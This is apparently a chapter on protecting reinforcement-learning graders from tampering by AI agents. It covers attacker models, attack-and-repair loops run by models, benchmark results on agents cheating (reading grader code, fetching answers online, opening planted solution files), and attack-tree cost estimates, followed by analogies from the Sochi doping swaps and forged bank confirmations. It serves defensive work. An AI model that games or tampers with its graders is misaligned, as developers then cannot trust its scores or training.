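An audit during training finds tampering only after the agent has earned reward for it. A designer can find many of the weaknesses that allow it earlier by attacking the finished design. The designer describes the assumed attacker, lists the routes to full reward, has people or models try them, fixes the weaknesses they find, and checks that honest work still passes. The designer can also use the results to estimate the cost of tampering.

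### Describing the attacker

The description should state what the attacker knows, what it can reach and how much effort it can put in. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents that work together, for example, the developers assumed that agents would use any capability the environment gave them. Inside their container, the agents could rewrite almost any file, but they couldn't set the clock or interfere with other users' processes. The developers therefore trusted only the software that isolates the container and the services that run outside it.

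The attacker may well have read the grader's code. Houlamy and colleagues point out that published grading code can be in an agent's training data or on a website it is allowed to visit. In their framework, only the expected answers and a random seed must stay secret. For the import task, the developer might write that the agent knows the grader's code, can run any command in its own container and has 5,000 episodes of about an hour each, but that it doesn't know the grading machine's passwords or which customer records the grader will sample.

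### Listing routes and trying the easy ones

The list of routes can start with the six places where an agent could corrupt the process that produces the score. It should also include everything the agent can read. In 60 of the environments used for *Avalon-M1*, some part of the reference answer reached the agent, most often through feedback messages.

Some attacks need no skill, so they are worth trying first. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, giving the same answer to every case earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. The developers now test that an agent scores about zero if it passes every case, fails every case, submits nothing or repeats one answer.

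### Attacking and repairing with models

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, automates the rest of the procedure. The study, published in October 2026, begins with an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models tried to pass each task without doing the work or seeing the grader's code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a judge model classified 3,632 as cheating. Those attempts covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the tasks audited. People checked the first 49 of these tasks and found no false positives.

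Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, earlier reported 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. Both papers give the same number of cheating attempts, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks. Both figures are minimums, because a stronger attacker or one with more attempts might have broken other tasks.

Zeng and colleagues first move grading to a separate environment. An attacking model then reads the grader's code and gets up to three attempts to cheat. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files that cross to the grader. Each repair has to pass three checks:

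- A reviewing model confirms that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed what the task requires.
- Known honest solutions still pass.
- A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code solves the task from its original instructions.

If a repair fails a check, the repairing model gets the reason and tries again. If it passes, the attacking model starts on the repaired version. This continues for up to 15 rounds.

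On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna, a fairly weak model, did both the attacking and the repairing. Stronger models then tested 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| What Opus 5 was trying to do | Original tasks | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
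| Cheat without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat with a list of known methods | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest solving barely changed. Separation provided most of the protection against attackers who hadn't seen the code, which fits the earlier comparison of isolation mechanisms, but it hardly affected attackers who had. Only repair substantially lowered their success rate, and the gains shrank with each round. The first two rounds lowered it by 19 percentage points, and the next thirteen by another 14.

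The row for known methods shows the risk of testing only with published attacks. After repair, Opus 5 did worse with the list of known methods than without hints, probably because the list led it to try methods that no longer worked. A designer who tried only those methods would have reported a success rate of 5%.

### What the last figure implies for secrecy

After all the repairs, reading the grader's code still raised Opus 5's success rate from 12.1% to 63.1%. If the design's safety depends on keeping that code secret, one leak could undo most of the protection. An agent in training may not need a leak, because it can learn something about how the grader works from each score. The 63.1% is therefore the figure to plan with, though it includes cheating through weak tests as well as tampering.

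The success rate also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5 broke 73 of the 102 tasks at least once after reading the code, and about 88% of its attempts on those 73 succeeded. It failed all three attempts on each of the other 29. Three failures are weak evidence that a task is safe, because if Opus 5 could break a task half the time, it would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

Houlamy and colleagues note that in this design the verdict still comes from the environment where the agent's code runs. Their own framework keeps the expected answers elsewhere, and attackers who had read its code passed in only 25% of completed attempts. The two studies used different tasks and attackers, so the gap between 63% and 25% is only suggestive, but keeping answers out of reach is a sounder plan than keeping code secret. Models converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to the new framework at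 a median cost of about $10 each, and the new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts.

The attacking model should have the code during testing as well. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code, the finished graders were much weaker, and Opus 5 broke them in 91.2% of informed attempts. Repairing only the grader, so that it received only a fixed list of files, left the rate at 86.6%.

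With the same three checks, a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks left the informed success rate at 83.3%. Repeated repair used more computing, which may explain some of its advantage over the single repair, but it cost only about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

The 102 tasks were ones that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and cheat on, so they don't represent all tasks. Results on two other sets were less favourable. On 53 tasks about speeding up programs for graphics chips, repair lowered Opus 5's informed success rate only from 92.5% to 81.1%. On 155 automatically generated command-line tasks, that rate fell from 95.1% to 74.2%, and Opus 5's honest solve rate also fell, from 96.3% to 90.3%.

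### Checking the repair

The usual test of a repair is to repeat the attack that prompted it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a coding task for which this wasn't enough. The repair removed a protected file from one location, and the recorded attack failed. But a readable copy remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Every repair therefore needs to be tested with new attempts. The old attack is still worth adding to the scripted cheats that a grader must reject before release.

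When one route is blocked, agents often find another. After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed answers from the version history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions got them from the internet. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environments during the training run. They advise repairing the underlying property, which here means making sure the agent can't reach the answers by any route.

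Repairs can also reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues ran their procedure without the three checks, the informed success rate fell further, to 57.5%. But the honest success rate also fell, to 71.2%, so part of the apparent improvement came from the grader rejecting more solutions overall. The fresh attempt at the task catches errors that replaying old solutions misses. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed, but a new honest solution failed because the repair had stopped a file that the solution needed from reaching the grader.

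Repairing a task may make it harder, even if it remains solvable. In the study by Luo and colleagues, three models originally passed a robot-modelling task by retrieving the answer from outside. After a repair blocked outside access, each model tried the task three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. In training, such a task may give a model too little reward to learn from, and the developer may have to replace it with an easier one.

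### Calculating the cheapest route

So far, the import example has measured the difficulty of tampering by the number of commands in a finished attack. Attack trials allow a better measure, the time an attacker needs to find a working attack. If each attempt takes $t$ hours and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time to the first success is $t/p$.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt takes half an hour and that attackers succeed in forging the tests in one attempt out of 2, the database measurement in one out of 10 and the receiving service's log in one out of 40. Forging each measurement then takes an average of $0.5/0.5 = 1$ hour, $0.5/0.1 = 5$ hours and $0.5/0.025 = 20$ hours, respectively. The grader requires all three measurements to pass, so forging them separately takes an average of 26 hours.

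However, one administrator account has access to all three sensors, and attackers take it over in one attempt out of 12. This takes 6 hours, which lowers the estimated time needed to defeat the design from 26 hours to 6.

Security engineers organise such calculations as *attack trees*. They add up the costs of the necessary steps, using the cheapest option wherever there are alternatives. This can overestimate the total when one step serves more than one purpose. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs \$30, following an employee through the door costs \$80, and a forged badge that works at both costs \$100. Choosing the cheapest option at each barrier gives a total of \$110, but the intruder could pass both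 with the badge for \$100.

The calculation should therefore compare complete attacks:

$$C = \min_{S}\sum_{i\in S} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$, and $S$ ranges over the sets of steps that together earn full reward. In the import example, taking the cheapest option for each sensor would give $1+5+6=12$ hours, because it would charge for the account only at the log and ignore that the same account opens the other two sensors. Comparing complete attacks gives the correct figure of 6.

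The developer now splits the account. The result depends on which sensors still share one and how hard each new account is to take over:

| Arrangement | Cheapest complete attack | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| One account for all three sensors | Take over the account | 6 |
| Database and log share an account | Forge the tests, take over the shared account | 7 |
| Three accounts, each costing 6 | Forge the tests and the database measurement, take over the log's account | 12 |
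| Three accounts, with the log's costing at least 20 | Forge all three measurements | 26 |

Splitting the account only doubles the time needed to tamper unless the developer also strengthens the log's new account. The split doesn't help if the three passwords are in one file that an attacker can reach in 6 hours, because tampering then takes 6 hours again. Routes around the sensors also limit the total. If an attacker can escape from its container and change the score in 10 hours, defeating the last arrangement takes only 10 hours.

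These figures are much less certain than they look. One success in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.06% to 13%, so forging the log could take between 4 and 800 hours on average. If it takes 4 hours, the last arrangement would take 10 hours to defeat, even if nobody can escape from the container. A cautious developer would use the lowest plausible time for each route and make more attempts on the routes that determine the total.

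### What the estimate leaves out

The minimum covers only the listed routes. Adding a route can lower it but never raise it, so a missing route can make the estimate too high. Other routes may exist even if the attacking model doesn't find them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language model, describes rerunning an attacking agent after each repair until it found no successful exploit in any environment. That is a sensible stopping rule, but it can miss exploits. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 found a way to cheat on one repaired task after their attacking model had failed three times in a row.

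Comparing the tampering routes that two attackers find gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one finds 6 routes and the other finds 5, including 3 of the same ones. The first attacker then found 60% of the second one's routes. If it also found 60% of all routes, there are about 10 in total, and the two attackers together have found 8. Models that share blind spots will find more of the same routes than independent attackers would, so the true total is probably higher.

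A designer can also plant weaknesses to see which ones attackers find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) puts solutions and tests in a folder marked off limits and automatically detects every access. GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks without being told to cheat. Its true rate of cheating could be higher, since the method can't detect cheating by routes that nobody planted.

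Attackers also change, so an estimate made with one model may be badly wrong for the next, in either direction. Luo and colleagues measured the share of passed tasks on which Anthropic's models had cheated in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The share was 24% for Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. The test conditions varied, so the fall may not reflect better behaviour.

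A model can get better at finding weaknesses to exploit within a single training run. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained a small Qwen model on 256 coding tasks with known weaknesses, after showing it examples of cheating. Without repairs, the model cheated successfully in 36.9% of its attempts over the whole run. Repairing each task separately before training fixed only 9 of the 256, because the untrained model seldom found the weaknesses, and left the rate at 37.2%. Repairing tasks during training, as the model began to exploit them, and copying each repair to similar tasks cut the rate to 0.06%.

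Each of these two changes also worked well alone. When Lu and colleagues repaired tasks during training but didn't copy the repairs, the cheating rate was 0.30%. When they made all the repairs before training and copied them to similar tasks, they fixed 192 tasks and the rate was 0.05%. But 14 of the 19 remaining cases of cheating came from the 64 tasks they had missed, which had weaknesses the untrained model couldn't exploit. When repairs began only after a model was already cheating often, it stopped cheating on the training tasks within two steps but still cheated in 86% of attempts on new tasks without repairs.

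Effort that would deter a person may also be trivial in training. The developer's 5,000 episodes give the agent about 5,000 hours, so 26 hours is a small part of that time. If the agent spends those 26 hours once and training reinforces the result, they average about 19 seconds per episode. The agent may not have to rediscover each step. Houlamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that agents in its evaluations used a shared service to pass notes between runs.

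Preventing such carry-over makes tampering harder. The total of 26 hours assumes that the attacker keeps each success while working on the next measurement. If every episode starts afresh and allows one attempt at each measurement, all three attempts have to succeed in the same episode, which happens with probability $1/2 \times 1/10 \times 1/40 = 1/800$. The agent then needs about 800 episodes on average, compared with 12 if it can take over a shared account. If it tried in every one of 5,000 episodes, it would still succeed about six times, so the developer also needs the audits and alarms that operate during training.

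The cost of an attack doesn't measure how much harm it does. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) treats damage as a separate quantity and cost mainly as a guide to how likely an attack is. Forging the import measurements corrupts one task, while taking over a grading service that every task uses could corrupt the whole run. The developer should therefore require that the second attack cost more to carry out.

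### Acceptance checklist

A design is ready for training when the developer can answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the written description of the attacker assume that it has read the grader's code, and does it name everything that must stay secret?
2. Has someone tried every listed route, including those through shared accounts and the container itself?
3. Do agents that submit nothing or always give the same answer score about zero?
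4. Since the last repair, have attackers at least as capable as the agent made fresh attempts with the grader's code in hand?
5. Do known honest solutions and a new one still get full reward?
6. Does the cost estimate compare complete attacks, using the low end of each range?
7. Is that cost high enough for the number of episodes planned and the damage each route could do?
8. Has the developer decided what will trigger the next test, such as a new model, a changed grader or a sudden rise in scores?

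## Sealed sample bottles and laboratory data in the Russian doping case

An acceptance test covers only the attackers the designer thought of. The anti-doping controls at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia, included duplicate samples, tamper-evident bottles and custody records, but they depended on honest laboratory staff. In 2016, the laboratory's former director described how he and others had swapped athletes' urine samples. Tamper evidence worked better in 2019. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) already had an earlier copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, so it was able to discover that someone had edited the database.

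### How the bottles should have worked

In doping control, the desired outcome is that an athlete has taken no banned substances, and the measurement is a urine analysis. The sample goes into two bottles, A and B, which the athlete seals. The laboratory tests the A sample and tests it again if the result is suspicious. The athlete can then ask the laboratory to open the B bottle and repeat the analysis.

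A ratchet inside the cap lets it turn in only one direction, so opening the bottle should mean breaking the cap. Each bottle has a number, and the laboratory is supposed to know the number but not the athlete's name. A form records the number and the urine's specific gravity (its density relative to water). Chain-of-custody paperwork records who has held the bottles.

Sealed bottles don't help if the laboratory lies about its results. *The Independent Person Report* (2016), by Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor appointed by WADA to investigate, found that the Moscow laboratory did this from at least late 2011 until August 2015. The laboratory told the deputy sports minister about every positive first test, and he decided which athletes to protect. For those athletes, staff reported a negative result to WADA and falsified the laboratory's database. Because the laboratory, the grader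 in this case, was compromised, nobody had to tamper with the bottles.

At Sochi, foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so the staff couldn't falsify the analysis in the same way. The people behind the scheme changed the samples instead.

### Swapping the samples

McLaren based his account of the swap largely on the testimony of Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran both the Moscow and Sochi laboratories. Before the Games, protected athletes supplied clean urine, and Russia's security service, the FSB, stored it in a freezer next to the Sochi laboratory. During the Games, these athletes photographed the form after giving a sample and sent the picture to an official, so the conspirators knew which numbered bottles to swap.

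At night, when the foreign experts had gone, an employee passed both bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer with a maintenance worker's pass took the B bottle away and brought it back within two hours, with its cap removed but still usable. Rodchenkov's team added salt or water to clean urine to match the specific gravity on the form, then used it to replace the urine in both bottles. In the morning, the laboratory correctly reported that the replacement urine was clean. No Russian athlete tested positive at the Games.

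The scheme showed that a cap could be reopened without breaking it, which had been assumed impossible. McLaren watched an expert remove caps without leaving damage visible to an untrained eye. Some bottles may have been even easier to open. A disciplinary commission of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), chaired by the former Swiss president Samuel Schmid, reported that 15 of the bottles it had examined were probably never fully closed. The IOC (2017) suggested that whoever closed them had left them that way on purpose.

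The controls also required the laboratory and its guards to be independent of the team being tested. But Russia's Ministry of Sport financed the Moscow laboratory, and the FSB had an office in the Sochi laboratory. The people swapping the samples had passes, so the guards and locked doors did not keep them out. There had been some warning. According to the IOC, WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation in November 2013, but authorised the Sochi laboratory, under the same director, two months later.

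The B sample should have provided a check on the A sample. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how the same employee took both bottles to the hole in the wall, and both came back with clean urine from the same athlete, so any comparison would have found that they agreed. Two samples in the same custody are open to common-cause failure, however good their seals are. Sending each B bottle straight to a laboratory in another country would have forced the conspirators to corrupt a second institution.

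### What the examiners found

A laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland, had stored the Sochi samples since the Games, so investigators could still examine them when Rodchenkov, who had left Russia, went public in May 2016. He was an obviously flawed witness. He had helped run the scheme, and an earlier WADA commission had found that he demanded money to conceal positive tests, but McLaren judged him truthful about the swaps. His testimony was most useful because others could check the samples for the signs of tampering it implied: scratches inside the caps, added salt, and possibly another person's urine where an athlete had not supplied enough.

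McLaren's expert found scratches and marks on all 96 of the B bottles he examined from protected athletes at the Olympics. Marks on every bottle could mean that all of them had been tampered with, or that ordinary use also leaves marks. In *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017), the IOC said that McLaren's evidence was meant to show the overall scheme and was not enough to prove violations by individuals, so it commissioned a more careful study from the University of Lausanne.

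The Lausanne researchers practised on bottles from the same production lot and learned to distinguish tampering marks from those left by manufacture or normal closing. A second team checked their conclusions blind. Of 127 bottles from Russian athletes, 25 had several tampering marks, 18 had isolated ones and 84 had none. McLaren's expert examined a different set of bottles, so the results aren't directly comparable, but some of the marks that expert counted may well have had innocent causes.

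The researchers also estimated how much each finding proved. Several tampering marks were over 1,000 times more probable if someone had forced the bottle open than if nobody had. Isolated marks favoured neither explanation. Having no tampering marks was over 10 times more probable if the bottle had been used normally. These likelihood ratios combine with what an examiner believed beforehand:

$$\text{odds after examination} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

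Suppose the examiner first assumes that someone opened a quarter of the bottles, so the odds that any given bottle was opened are 1 to 3. Several marks on the cap raise those odds to more than 333 to 1, while a cap without marks lowers them to less than 1 to 30, or about 3%. Two or three of the 84 unmarked bottles could still have been opened.

The salt levels came from a separate test of the urine itself. The IOC's medical expert used 250 samples from the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver to establish a normal range for elite athletes. Thirteen of the Sochi samples contained far more sodium than a normal diet could explain. The two tests gave these results for the 127 samples:

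| | Several tampering marks | Isolated marks | No tampering marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high salt | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal salt | 15 | 16 | 83 |

If the two findings were unrelated, only about $25 \times 13/127 \approx 2.6$ samples would be expected to have both. Ten did, which is what swapping would produce. Each test also missed cases. The bottle with very high salt and no marks shows that bottles could be opened without leaving a trace. Normal salt is weak evidence against a swap, because a swap required extra salt only when the clean urine was not dense enough.

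DNA was strong evidence in a few cases, but it was uninformative in most because the replacement urine usually came from the same athlete. McLaren's team found no mismatch in 16 samples from athletes on the original list of protected competitors. They then targeted 12 athletes for whom Rodchenkov feared he had too little clean urine. Samples from two women, both ice hockey players, contained male DNA.

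Three more mismatches came from the Moscow laboratory. In December 2014, WADA asked it to keep all of its roughly 10,000 samples. According to McLaren, the laboratory instead destroyed about 8,000 that had passed the 90-day minimum storage period, and the FSB opened some of the remaining bottles overnight. An investigator should therefore secure the evidence before announcing an audit. Similarly, a developer who suspects tampering should copy the logs before changing anything the agent could notice.

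The scratches had been on the Sochi caps since February 2014, but they went unnoticed because nobody looked for them with a microscope. Tamper-evident seals work only if someone inspects them properly. If a fifth of bottles had clear tampering marks, as in the Lausanne study, a trained examiner checking 20 at random would have had a $1-0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$ chance of finding at least one marked bottle.

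### Why the court cleared 28 athletes

The IOC disqualified Russian athletes from the Sochi Games and banned them from future Games. Thirty-nine appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) found the evidence insufficient in 28 cases and restored those athletes' results. In the other 11, it confirmed the violations but replaced the lifetime ban with a ban from the 2018 Winter Olympics only.

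The court had to be "comfortably satisfied" that each athlete had taken part personally and knowingly, so proof that a swapping scheme existed was not enough. It also held that more serious allegations need more convincing evidence. Marks on a cap can show that someone opened the bottle, but not that the athlete knew about it.

The case of the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov met this standard by combining salt and DNA evidence. His samples contained more salt than is physiologically possible, so someone had altered them. The DNA was his own, so the replacement urine must have come from him. The court found no other plausible explanation and concluded that he had supplied clean urine in advance for the swap. The DNA match alone would not have shown a swap, but it implicated him once the salt had shown that one took place.

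In the case of the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov, the court decided that circumstantial evidence could not make up for the lack of direct evidence. The IOC (2017), however, had argued when deciding another athlete's case that challenging each piece of evidence separately was not enough when all the pieces supported each other. That argument is sound if the pieces are independent, but much of the evidence in the Sochi cases, including the list of protected athletes, came from Rodchenkov, so some of the agreement between the pieces may reflect their common source.

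A developer can act on weaker evidence than a court. If a fifth of the log files from one week of training fail their hash checks, the developer can discard the whole week's scores without working out which episodes were tampered with. Disqualifying a whole national team on similar evidence would punish innocent people.

### Later bottles

McLaren thought the bottles were still useful despite the Sochi findings. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2016) quoted him in July as saying that "relatively easy training" would let people spot problems at that summer's Olympics in Rio.

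The manufacturer, the Swiss company Berlinger, introduced a new model in September 2017. The Associated Press (2018) reported WADA's finding that people could open some of the new bottles by hand without leaving evidence, whether or not the bottles had been frozen. WADA recommended the 2016 model for the upcoming Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. In March 2018, after a customer reported that some bottles had cracked when frozen, Berlinger announced that it was leaving the business, according to WADA, though it later reversed that decision. The faulty 2017 model stayed in use, and the Sports Integrity Initiative reported that a Norwegian pole vaulter opened three of the bottles after a test that December.

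USADA, the US anti-doping agency, has since adopted polymer bottles with tamper-evident and anti-counterfeit features. A tender by UKAD, its British counterpart, requires an accredited institution independent of the manufacturer to test the equipment. It also requires that laboratories be able to reseal an opened bottle with a new, uniquely numbered seal. Independent testing seems more important than a new design, since a newer seal can be easier to defeat than the one it replaces, as the 2017 model was.

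### Two copies of the Moscow database

McLaren's second report shows how a record kept elsewhere can contradict a false one. From 2014, laboratories had to send WADA a steroid profile for every sample. For one prominent athlete, the Moscow laboratory reported a normal ratio of 1.3 between testosterone and a related steroid. The laboratory's own database, which held test results by sample number, gave the ratio as 6.7, which is strong evidence of doping. McLaren's scientific adviser learned of the difference in 2016 by asking the laboratory's new director for more information.

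At the end of October 2017, WADA obtained a copy of the database from a whistleblower. It covered January 2012 to August 2015, and WADA's investigators were satisfied that it was authentic. In September 2018, WADA reinstated RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, on condition that it provide access to the laboratory's data and stored samples. A WADA team copied the data in Moscow in January 2019. By July, according to a Sports Integrity Initiative timeline, the team had found inconsistencies between this copy and the whistleblower's.

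WADA's compliance committee concluded that someone had deleted or altered significant amounts of data in December 2018 and January 2019, just before the team made its copy. The Russian news agency TASS quotes the committee as saying that whoever was responsible back-dated computer systems and files to make the data appear unchanged since 2015. Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes* adds that the manipulation included false messages meant to incriminate Rodchenkov.

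A difference between two copies doesn't show which one is false, so WADA also needed evidence from the computers themselves. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), Russian authorities said that the database server had been using three disks constantly, but all the activity recorded on each disk had a creation date on a single day, which constant use can't explain. An attacker who back-dates files has to make all the dates consistent with the history they are supposed to show, which this attacker failed to do.

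Russian bodies reject the findings. The Investigative Committee of Russia says that its own examination found the files authentic and that the laboratory's former managers had connected to the database from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. Those connections might cast doubt on the whistleblower's copy, but they don't explain deletions in December 2018. RUSADA (2021) calls the assessment one-sided and says RUSADA was punished over data it never had access to.

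The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against RUSADA despite that objection in *CAS 2020/O/6689 WADA v. RUSADA* (2020). It applied the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than in the athletes' cases, and held that an anti-doping organisation can face consequences regardless of fault. It declared RUSADA non-compliant for two years, although WADA had sought four. During that period, Russian athletes could not display their flag or sing their anthem at the Tokyo and Beijing Olympics or at world championships, and Russia could not host such events, according to Play the Game (2020), which considered the sanctions too weak. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that WADA had also stopped the Moscow laboratory from analysing blood samples for athletes' long-term records.

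The early copy revealed the edits but could not undo all the damage. Inside the Games reported that the tampering cast doubt on the cases against 145 of the 298 most suspicious athletes. A source close to WADA expected that some of those cases could be saved but that many would fail.

A stored hash would have revealed the same edits, but not the contents of the deleted entries. If a developer may need to rescore old episodes, it is worth sending the log entries themselves and the raw readings behind them to a second custodian before anyone has a reason to change them.

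## Accounting frauds that forged independent confirmations

Sending log entries to a second custodian helps only if the grader can reach that custodian without going through the agent. Financial auditors have the same problem when they check a company's cash. The company's books and bank statements may both show €100 million in an account, but the company could have forged them. The auditor therefore asks the bank for the balance, a procedure called *confirmation*. In this case the company is the agent, the bank is an independent sensor, the auditor is the grader, and the outcome being checked is whether the money exists.

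*AS 2310* (2023) is the current US standard on audit confirmations from the PCAOB, the board that regulates audits of companies listed in the United States. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. That holds only while the company has no control over the communication between the auditor and the source, so a company that wants to fake a balance has to take over some part of it.

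### Where a company can interfere

A confirmation has four weak points:

1. *The address.* The auditor needs to know whom to ask and where to write. If those details come from the company, they may be false.
2. *The channel.* The request and the reply travel by post, by email or through an electronic service. Someone at the company may be able to intercept either one.
3. *The respondent.* A person at the bank looks up the balance and answers. The company may have told that person not to answer, or paid them to lie.
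4. *The document.* The auditor reads the reply and compares it with the books. The reply may be a forgery.

The wording of the request also matters. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies. With a *negative* confirmation, the bank replies only if it disagrees, so a request that never arrives looks the same as agreement. Negative confirmations therefore fail open, and the standard does not accept them as sufficient evidence by themselves.

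Three well-known frauds depended on different weak points:

| | Parmalat | Peregrine | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money claimed | €3.95 billion at Bank of America | About \$219 million at U.S. Bank (May 2011) | €1.9 billion in trustee accounts |
| Money found | No such account | About \$7 million | Probably none |
| Main weak point | Document | Address | Respondent |
| How it came to light | A direct question to the bank, during a shortage of cash | A new channel to the bank | The auditor could not confirm the balance |

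### Parmalat's letter from Bank of America

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that at the end of 2002 its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, held €3.95 billion in cash and securities in an account at Bank of America in New York. Bonlat's auditors certified its financial statements based on a confirmation that appeared to come from the bank. According to a complaint by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the confirmation was forged and the bank account did not exist.

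Bank of America would have denied having such an account if it had received the auditors' request. So either the request never reached the bank or the bank's answer never reached the auditors. A forged letter can pass for a confirmation only if the request or the real reply also fails to arrive.

The fraud came to light in December 2003, when Parmalat's auditors, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, asked Bank of America about the document. The bank said it was not authentic, as Just Food reported on 19 December, the day Parmalat disclosed the shortfall. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy five days later, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented investors.

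Some signs of trouble didn't depend on any letter. Parmalat had tried to raise \$100 million by selling notes, which is odd for a company with almost €4 billion available, and the sale failed after auditors raised questions about some of its accounts. The SEC also alleged that Parmalat told investors it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt. The debt was still outstanding, so its holders could have contradicted the company without knowing anything about the bank account.

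### Peregrine's post office box

Russell Wasendorf, the founder of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole from its customers for about twenty years. The fullest account of his method is a 2014 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa in *United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. U.S. Bank, N.A.* Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and put it on a forged bank statement as the bank's address, so letters that regulators then sent to the bank reached him. He replied with statements he had altered in Photoshop and printed on inkjet printers.

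Peregrine's outside auditor mailed her confirmation request to the same post office box. The CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and name the recipient. They gave her the request and its envelope to post. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. The CFTC permanently barred the auditor from practising before it.

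The auditor, the CFTC and the industry's self-regulator, the National Futures Association (NFA), were all checking the account. Because they all used the same false address, the three checks gave no more protection than one would have, as with sensors that share a channel.

Wasendorf also told the real bank in January 2008 to allow no balance confirmations on the account, and in 2009 he asked it to send all inquiries to two named employees. He repeatedly asked them to tell him about any questions. The employees complied without knowing about the fraud. One of them, who never asked him why, testified that he was more persistent about this than other clients.

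### The true balance that nobody followed up

This arrangement failed once, more than a year before the collapse. In May 2011 Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked one of those two employees to confirm the balance. She emailed the true figure, \$7,181,336.36, directly to the NFA, when Peregrine had been reporting more than \$200 million.

Wasendorf found out and told her there had been a mistake. She gave him a copy of the confirmation form, and on the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of \$218,650,550.96. The Iowa court found that the NFA accepted the new figure without question. The two figures differed by a factor of thirty. If the NFA had replied to the employee's email to ask which was right, that would probably have ended the fraud.

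The bank's own form contained another clue. It gave a false address for the bank, P.O. Box 706, and a real employee of the bank returned it to the NFA without correcting the error.

A grader should therefore record a correction as a second reading and never overwrite the first. If the receiving service in the import example first reports 9,700 records and a later message corrects this to 10,000, the grader should keep both figures and give no reward until someone has queried the service again.

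### What electronic confirmation changed

In 2012 the NFA pressed Peregrine to let the bank confirm its balances electronically through a service called Confirmation.com. Wasendorf resisted but then agreed, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*, which relayed the service's own account. He attempted suicide on 9 July and left a signed confession. He later pleaded guilty to embezzling \$215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

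Confirmation.com had an interest in crediting its own product. Its founder, Brian Fox, is also the source in Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) for the claim that agreeing to electronic confirmation made Wasendorf realise he was caught. Fox said the NFA pressed hardest in the weeks before Wasendorf's suicide attempt. But farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication with no stake in the service, also attributes the end of the fraud to the NFA's switch from paper to electronic statements. The court's finding that Wasendorf acted because he sensed "that his fraud was being uncovered" also fits this account.

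The new channel probably ended the fraud because the bank was going to answer in 2012 through a service that Wasendorf did not run, and the regulator was insisting on an answer. Using an electronic channel was not enough by itself, since the email of May 2011 contained the true balance and the fraud continued. A telephone call to a number the NFA had looked up itself could have produced the same result years earlier.

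Wasendorf could resist the new channel at first because it needed his agreement. An auditor can't force a bank to disclose a client's balance, but can refuse to approve the accounts until the client consents. A grader that fails closed doesn't need the agent's consent.

The National Futures Association (2013) accepted all 21 recommendations from an independent review of its Peregrine audits. U.S. Bank, which the CFTC had accused of misusing and improperly holding customers' money, agreed to a court order to pay \$18 million to Peregrine's customers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay \$18 Million* (2015). The two employees responsible for the account testified that they hadn't known what it was for, so they could have confirmed its balance but not whose money it was.

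### Wirecard's trustee accounts

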